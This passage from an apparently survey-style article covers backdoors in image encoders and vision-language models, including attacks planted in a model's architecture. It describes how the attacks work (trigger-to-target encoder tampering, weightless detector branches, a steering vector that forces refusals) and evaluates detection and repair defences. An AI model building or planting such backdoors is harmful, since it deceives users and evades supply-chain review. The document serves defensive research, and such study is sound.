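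| MIMIC | Retrains the encoder to imitate a clean one | ResNet-50 | ASR below 4%, then up to 47.5% after more fine-tuning |
| MARTINI | Reconstructs triggers and retrains on them | ResNet-50 | ASR of 99.9%, then 81.5% after more fine-tuning |
| DeDe | Rebuilds the image from its vector and looks for differences | ResNet-50, CLIP | Rejected 79% and 89% of clean images |
| CLIP-Inspector | Reconstructs a trigger using unrelated images, then repairs the model | CLIP | Flagged 5 of 5; ASR of 2.15% after repair |

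CLIP-Inspector was the only clear success. Its ASR of 2.15% is about what a model unaffected by the trigger would score with 45 classes, and clean accuracy stayed at 95.1%. But Jin and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for clean CLIP models, and they had to modify the method because its developers designed it for a different way of adapting CLIP.

MIMIC's results depended on which encoder it imitated. When that encoder was truly clean, the ASR rose only to 7–20% after further fine-tuning. The 47.5% figure came from imitating a pruned copy of the suspect encoder instead. A low ASR straight after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor is gone, especially if the owner plans to fine-tune the model again.

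### Encoders inside vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures by passing an encoder's output to a language model. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, two widely used open models, keep their image encoders frozen, so their own training cannot remove a backdoor from the encoder.

In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tampered with the image encoders of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP ViT-L, and MiniGPT-4 uses EVA ViT-G, which was trained by filling in hidden parts of images. The attacker alters the encoder so that any picture with a faint trigger produces nearly the same output as a chosen picture, here a cat on a rug. The language model is unchanged and bases its description on the encoder's output.

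The attack made both models describe the cat in 98 to 100% of triggered pictures from five datasets. On eight captioning and question-answering tests, the trigger caused an average relative error of 77.6% in LLaVA. Without the trigger, LLaVA's scores fell by only 1.4 points on average.

The backdoor also worked in the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA without further training by the attacker. This version can use the same encoder as the 7-billion-parameter one. DECREE did not detect the tampering in either encoder.

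Some of the effect on CLIP does not require a backdoor. Similar faint noise made the untouched CLIP encoder produce the cat description for 10 to 53% of pictures, depending on the dataset. The untouched EVA encoder did so for at most 3%, so nearly all of the attack's success on EVA came from the altered weights.

This attack requires control over the model's weights. When Liu and Zhang tried to get the same result by poisoning captions, the average similarity between triggered pictures and the chosen picture rose only from 0.120 to 0.126 on one CLIP ViT. A caption can link a trigger with the word "cat", but it contains too little detail to reproduce a particular scene.

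### Checking what the encoder reports

Three defences from 2026 look for signs that an encoder's output does not match the picture. For BackdoorIDS, Huang, Li and colleagues covered more and more of a picture and saw that its vector jumped suddenly if the picture contained a trigger but changed gradually if it was clean. The defender therefore groups the vectors of the partly covered copies by similarity and flags the picture if they form more than one group.

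| Attack | Encoder | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 95.8% | 17.4% |
| Drupe | ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 19.2% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 95.8% | 25.8% |
| Liu and Zhang's attack | LLaVA-1.5, ViT-L | 97.0% | 23.8% |

The two BadCLIP rows show that the method works about equally well on a CNN and a ViT. By contrast, Doan and colleagues' patch processing detected 83.0% of triggered images on the ViT but only 63.1% on the ResNet-50. The main problem with BackdoorIDS is that it rejects clean images. If these rejections count as errors, the ViT's accuracy falls from 61.4% to 46.9%.

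*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to turn the encoder's vector back into a picture. If an image of a cat with the trigger is reconstructed as a banana, the vector is suspicious. The method uses a second encoder, DINOv2, to check whether the original and the reconstruction show the same thing, since even a good reconstruction may differ in viewpoint and detail.

They tested seven attacks, four on ResNet-18 and three on CLIP ViTs, and measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect detector scores 1 on this measure, and guessing scored about 0.5 in this test. *DEFUSE* scored between 0.81 and 0.96. The local outlier method of Huang, Erfani and colleagues, which looks for isolated vectors, matched *DEFUSE* at 0.96 on the caption-poisoning attack they had developed it for. It scored only 0.47 to 0.79 on the other six attacks, so it is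 unreliable as a general check.

An attacker who knows about *DEFUSE* can add noise to a triggered image to make the reconstruction look more consistent. This lowered the AUC to 0.78, but the defender could raise it to 0.90 by adding random noise. Chen, Gui and colleagues tested this on only 50 images.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Defense*, skip the reconstruction and compare the suspect encoder directly with trusted ones, such as DINOv2 and CLIP. Separately trained encoders tend to represent the same pictures as similar. The researchers use clean images to train a small network to recognise whether vectors from different encoders come from the same picture. If the suspect encoder's vector for a cat picture containing the trigger resembles a truck's, while DINOv2's resembles a cat's, the network detects a mismatch. A second version of the network moves the suspect vector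 back towards one that matches the trusted encoders' vectors.

Across seven attacks on image-only encoders, the average AUC was 0.94, and the average attack success rate (ASR) after correcting the vectors was 3.4%. The method was weaker against adversarial examples, with an average AUC of 0.76. Agreement between encoders evidently comes from what they have learned, because there was almost no agreement between networks with the same architectures but random weights.

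### Architecture or origin?

For someone choosing an encoder, its source matters more than whether it is a CNN or a ViT. Architecture does have some effect, since on the same poisoned web data, the square with correct captions succeeded five times as often on ResNet-50 as on ViT-B/16. But the attacker chooses both the trigger and the captions, and a square with false captions worked almost perfectly on both models. An attacker who can alter the weights has even more freedom, and the attacks on LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 show that large ViTs offer little resistance to such tampering.

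The origins of an encoder's weights and of its training data need different checks. Downloading the encoder from its original publisher and verifying the file protects against altered copies uploaded by third parties. It doesn't protect against poisoned pictures in the training data, which the publisher may not have noticed. Large image datasets are often lists of web links, so the pictures can change after someone has compiled the list.

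The same problem limits defences that rely on a trusted encoder. Two encoders with different architectures could learn the same trigger if both were trained on the same poisoned pictures, and they would then give matching outputs for a triggered image. A reference encoder is most useful if its training data came from a different source. A user who trusts an encoder that much might do better to build on it instead.

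## Can the architecture itself carry a backdoor?

An architectural backdoor is part of a network's structure, not its learned weights, so it remains even if the owner retrains the network from scratch on clean data. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea with CNNs, and later studies built similar backdoors into Swin, VMamba and models that combine images with text. The attacker doesn't need to poison any images or control training, but the victim has to use the attacker's version of the model's code.

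### A connection that training cannot change

A network's definition lists its operations and the connections between them. Training sets the weights, but some operations, such as taking an average or a maximum, have none. An attacker can combine such operations into a detector that reads the image directly, and then connect the detector to a late layer. In simplified form, that layer computes

h′ = h + d(x) v

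where h is what the ordinary network computes from the image x, and v is a fixed vector of large numbers. The detector's output d(x) is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise.

Suppose h holds the class scores, 6 for "cat" and 1 for "truck", and v adds 20 to "truck". On a clean picture the scores stay the same. With the trigger they become 6 and 21, so the model outputs "truck". If the owner retrains the network and the same picture now scores 9 and −2, the trigger changes the scores to 9 and 18, and the output is still "truck".

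In an ordinary backdoor, the weights detect the trigger, so replacing them with random numbers and retraining on clean data removes the detector. An architectural detector remains because it has no weights to replace. Training on clean data doesn't weaken it either, because its output d(x) is 0 on every clean image, so the extra term affects neither the loss nor the weight updates. Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, trained networks with and without such backdoors from the same random seed, and the resulting weights were identical to the last bit.

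This works only if the detector outputs 0 on clean images. If it often outputs 0.1 instead, it causes errors during training, and the later layers can learn to correct them by subtracting the detector's contribution. Bober-Irizar and colleagues saw this happen with some designs. Their detector also had to read the original image, because the attacker cannot know how a trigger will look after several layers that the victim has not yet trained.

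### Retraining from scratch

Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared their attack with BadNets and with a "handcrafted" attack that edits the weights of a trained network. Their attack does not target a chosen class, so they measured accuracy on triggered images instead of an ASR. Low accuracy means the attack works. The trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel checkerboard in a corner of the image. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, in percent, for a victim who uses the attacker's model unchanged.

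| Attack | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 77.8 |
| BadNets | 81.2 | 10.1 |
| Handcrafted | 77.0 | 19.6 |
| Architectural | 80.2 | 10.0 |

Without retraining, the architectural attack has no advantage over BadNets, since both reduce accuracy to chance. This compares the best of 50 models for each attack, because an attacker could also choose which one to publish. When the researchers took models trained on German traffic signs and fine-tuned them on Belgian ones, the handcrafted backdoor vanished after one pass through the data and BadNets faded gradually, but the architectural backdoor remained.

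In the strictest test, the attacker trained a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, then the victim reset all the weights and retrained the network to recognise the faces of 12 celebrities. The researchers repeated this 50 times for each attack. After retraining, the trigger had no more effect on the BadNets and handcrafted models than on a model that never had a backdoor. With the architectural backdoor, accuracy on triggered images fell to chance, about an eighth of the accuracy on clean ones. In their example, the model identified every triggered face as Will Smith. Accuracy on clean images was also somewhat lower, but an owner might not notice this without a backdoor-free version for comparison.

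The class that the detector's signal favoured, Will Smith, depended on the victim's training and was not the attacker's choice, because the signal entered before the last layers, whose weights the attacker could not predict. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also modified a program that designs networks automatically, to see whether it would find backdoored architectures by itself. Those it found had a weak effect, and almost all lost it within a few passes of fine-tuning. *Neural Architectural Backdoors*, also from 2022, takes another approach to avoiding a hand-made detector, using a trained generator to produce a different trigger for each image.

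Langford and colleagues removed the main limitations of the original attack by designing one that works with any trigger pattern and can target a chosen class. All 12 variants they built into ResNet18 had a 100% attack success rate on CIFAR-10 with no loss of clean accuracy. Eleven slowed the network by only 3.5 to 8%, but the twelfth made it more than a hundred times slower, which any user would notice.

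They also proved that one form of the backdoor survives any amount of retraining, provided the owner does not change the architecture. When the trigger appears, this form sets the network's output to zero whatever the weights are. A zeroed output also sends no correction back through the network, so even retraining on correctly labelled images that contain the trigger cannot teach the network to ignore it.

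### A backdoor in VMamba's scan

*BadScan* puts an architectural backdoor in VMamba, a state-space model that scans an image's patches along four routes. The trigger is an invisible relation between the pixel values of two small squares at fixed places. When the altered code finds this relation, it scrambles the scan, so the rest of the network receives a jumbled picture. For example, it can pick patches at random, with repeats, and drop a fifth of them.

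The attacker must persuade the victim to use the altered model code and later be able to modify the images the model classifies. Like the 2022 attack, this one causes errors but doesn't let the attacker choose which wrong answer the model gives. The table shows VMamba's accuracy, in percent, on clean images and then on triggered ones.

| Attack | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 66.1 / 49.8 | 93.4 / 66.5 |
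| WaNet | 67.4 / 59.2 | 93.5 / 87.0 |
| BadScan | 93.0 / 6.0 | 94.0 / 15.0 |

BadScan does far more damage than BadNets and WaNet, but the results are not directly comparable. The same network has a clean accuracy of about 66% on ImageNet in two rows and 93% in the third. A backdoor that is inactive on clean images cannot raise accuracy by 27 points, so the tests probably used different sets of classes. BadNets and WaNet also had the harder goal of making the network mistake one particular class for another.

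The figures for BadScan also look imprecise. Nearly all are whole percentages, as they would be with a test set of only 100 images. On CIFAR-10, VMamba's clean accuracy ranged from 77% to 94% depending on the settings of the trigger and the scrambled scan, neither of which should affect clean images. The detector may sometimes have reacted to clean images, or the test sets may have been too small. Even so, the attack clearly works, since accuracy on triggered images never exceeded 29% in these settings.

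The retraining test shows the difference between the two kinds of backdoor more clearly. The researchers took models trained on ImageNet and either fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 or retrained them on it from scratch.

| Attack | After fine-tuning | After training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 80.1 / 78.4 | 93.8 / 93.6 |
| WaNet | 80.5 / 82.8 | 93.4 / 93.8 |
| ReFool | 81.2 / 67.8 | 94.0 / 93.8 |
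| BadScan | 91.1 / 9.3 | 94.0 / 15.0 |

Training from scratch necessarily removed all three ordinary backdoors. Fine-tuning removed two of them, but ReFool's reflections still lowered the model's accuracy by 13 points. The paper nevertheless describes all three as fully mitigated.

An attacker who can rewrite the code could just as well scramble the tokens of a ViT, so this kind of attack is not specific to VMamba's scan. BadScan's trigger may also be fragile, since it depends on exact pixel values that JPEG compression or resizing would probably disturb. The researchers did not test this.

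### Can a reviewer find it in the code?

BadScan has to switch between two scans, and a reviewer might well ask why an image model compares the pixels of two corners. Langford and colleagues hid their backdoors more carefully, using only operations that are common in neural networks. They warned 11 people from a university computer science department, nearly all of them students, about backdoors and gave them two minutes to review each of several model files. The participants found the backdoor in 37% of 30 reviews of backdoored files, including four of six for ConvNeXt and one of six for Swin. They also suspected something harmless in 40% of 25 reviews of clean files.

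A newer study gave reviewers more than two minutes, and they did worse. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, recruited 14 machine-learning practitioners, most of them PhD students. Each had 15 minutes to compare clean and backdoored files for two models, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. Nobody raised a security concern, and most preferred the backdoored version of both models. After a warning and five more minutes, one participant found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL and nobody found the one in BLIP. The participants saw only the relevant files, whereas a real reviewer would have to search a whole repository.

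Both studies are too small to give a reliable detection rate. In January 2024, Langford and colleagues also tested whether two chatbots could find the backdoors. Bard found many of them but also raised false alarms, and GPT-3.5 found none. Both chatbots are long obsolete, so the results are weak evidence of what a current model would find.

Briglia and colleagues built a backdoor that responds to a word in the user's question, not to the image. When the word appears, the backdoor adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, much like the steering that Karayalçin and colleagues used to study backdoored ViTs. This made Qwen3-VL refuse every question containing the trigger word. Unlike the simpler attacks, this one should lose its intended effect if the victim retrains the model from scratch, because the attacker calculated the vector for one particular set of weights. But few users could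 afford to retrain such a model.

### Inspecting the computation graph

A computation graph contains every operation a model performs and the connections between them. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) recommends comparing the finished model's graph with the intended architecture. An extra branch, an unfamiliar operation or a direct path from the input to the output deserves an explanation. The check takes few resources and no data.

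Bober-Irizar and colleagues had already suggested rejecting any architecture with a direct path from input to output. That rule would catch their own attack, but it would miss a backdoor that Langford and colleagues later built into GoogLeNet, a CNN, because that backdoor reads only the network's own class scores. Attackers can also spread the trigger detector over several layers so that no single part looks suspicious. Harmless graphs can look suspicious too. Langford and colleagues note that part of the graph of YOLOv5, a popular object detector, closely resembles a backdoor.

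Comparing graphs also requires a trustworthy original. ResNet-50 has many independent implementations, but the only implementation of a new architecture may be the one under suspicion. The reviewer would then have to work from the written description.

Software that trains, compiles or exports a model can add operations to its graph even when the source code is clean. In *(A)iSpy* (2026), compromised software adds seven operations to the exported graph to leak hidden information about the training. *ShadowLogic* (2025) plants backdoors in the graphs of language models. It notes that the documentation for ONNX Runtime, which runs models in the common ONNX format, describes no built-in way to sign a graph or verify its integrity. The model's owner therefore has to inspect the exported file as well as the code.

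Most defences developed for poisoned models help little here. Fine-pruning, for instance, removes inactive channels but leaves the extra connection in place. Formal verification can prove that no small change to a given picture activates a hidden branch, but Childress and colleagues report that it does not yet scale to large models. If the owner finds the branch, they can remove it, check the model again and export it with trusted tools, since a compromised tool could put the branch back.

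Two other defences don't require finding the branch. Langford and colleagues added trainable layers before the network's input and after its output. The layers before the input distort the image in a way the attacker cannot predict, so the fixed detector no longer receives the pattern it was built to detect. This disrupted the backdoors they tested, with little loss of accuracy.

Briglia and colleagues instead monitor the model while it runs. Their detector learns how much the internal state normally changes from one layer to the next and flags unusual jumps. On BLIP, it caught 92.4% of triggered inputs and falsely flagged 9.9% of clean ones. On Qwen3-VL, it caught all 500 triggered inputs and falsely flagged 2.6% of clean ones. They acknowledge that an attacker could make the jump less visible by spreading it over many layers.

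Nobody knows how common architectural backdoors are. Childress and colleagues describe a commercial scanner, Guardian, that flagged about 51,700 models on the sharing site Hugging Face for security problems of all kinds. Some alerts were for suspected architectural backdoors, including one in the public model SoccerTwos. According to the survey, no public analysis has shown that a trigger activates any of these suspected backdoors.

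### The risk of borrowed code

Hugging Face hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026). Some work only if the user allows the uploader's code to run. Briglia and colleagues point out that models from large companies such as Microsoft require this too, so users have little reason to see the request as a warning.

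Code of this kind could do worse than misclassify pictures, such as steal files, but a careful user can prevent that by running it in isolation. In the 2023 conference version of their paper, Bober-Irizar and colleagues stress that their attacker doesn't need the ability to run arbitrary code. The backdoor consists of ordinary network operations, so it works inside an isolated environment and remains when the user exports the finished model.

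Adopting a new architecture can therefore add a route of attack, even if the design resists poisoned data well. Standard software libraries include ResNet and ViT, but someone who wants to try a recent state-space model may have to copy its definition from a stranger's repository. Small differences from the published design rarely raise suspicion, because even versions of ResNet differ from one another. A safer approach is to take the definition from the original authors or a maintained library and load any downloaded weights into it. This keeps out a malicious structure, but not a backdoor in the weights.
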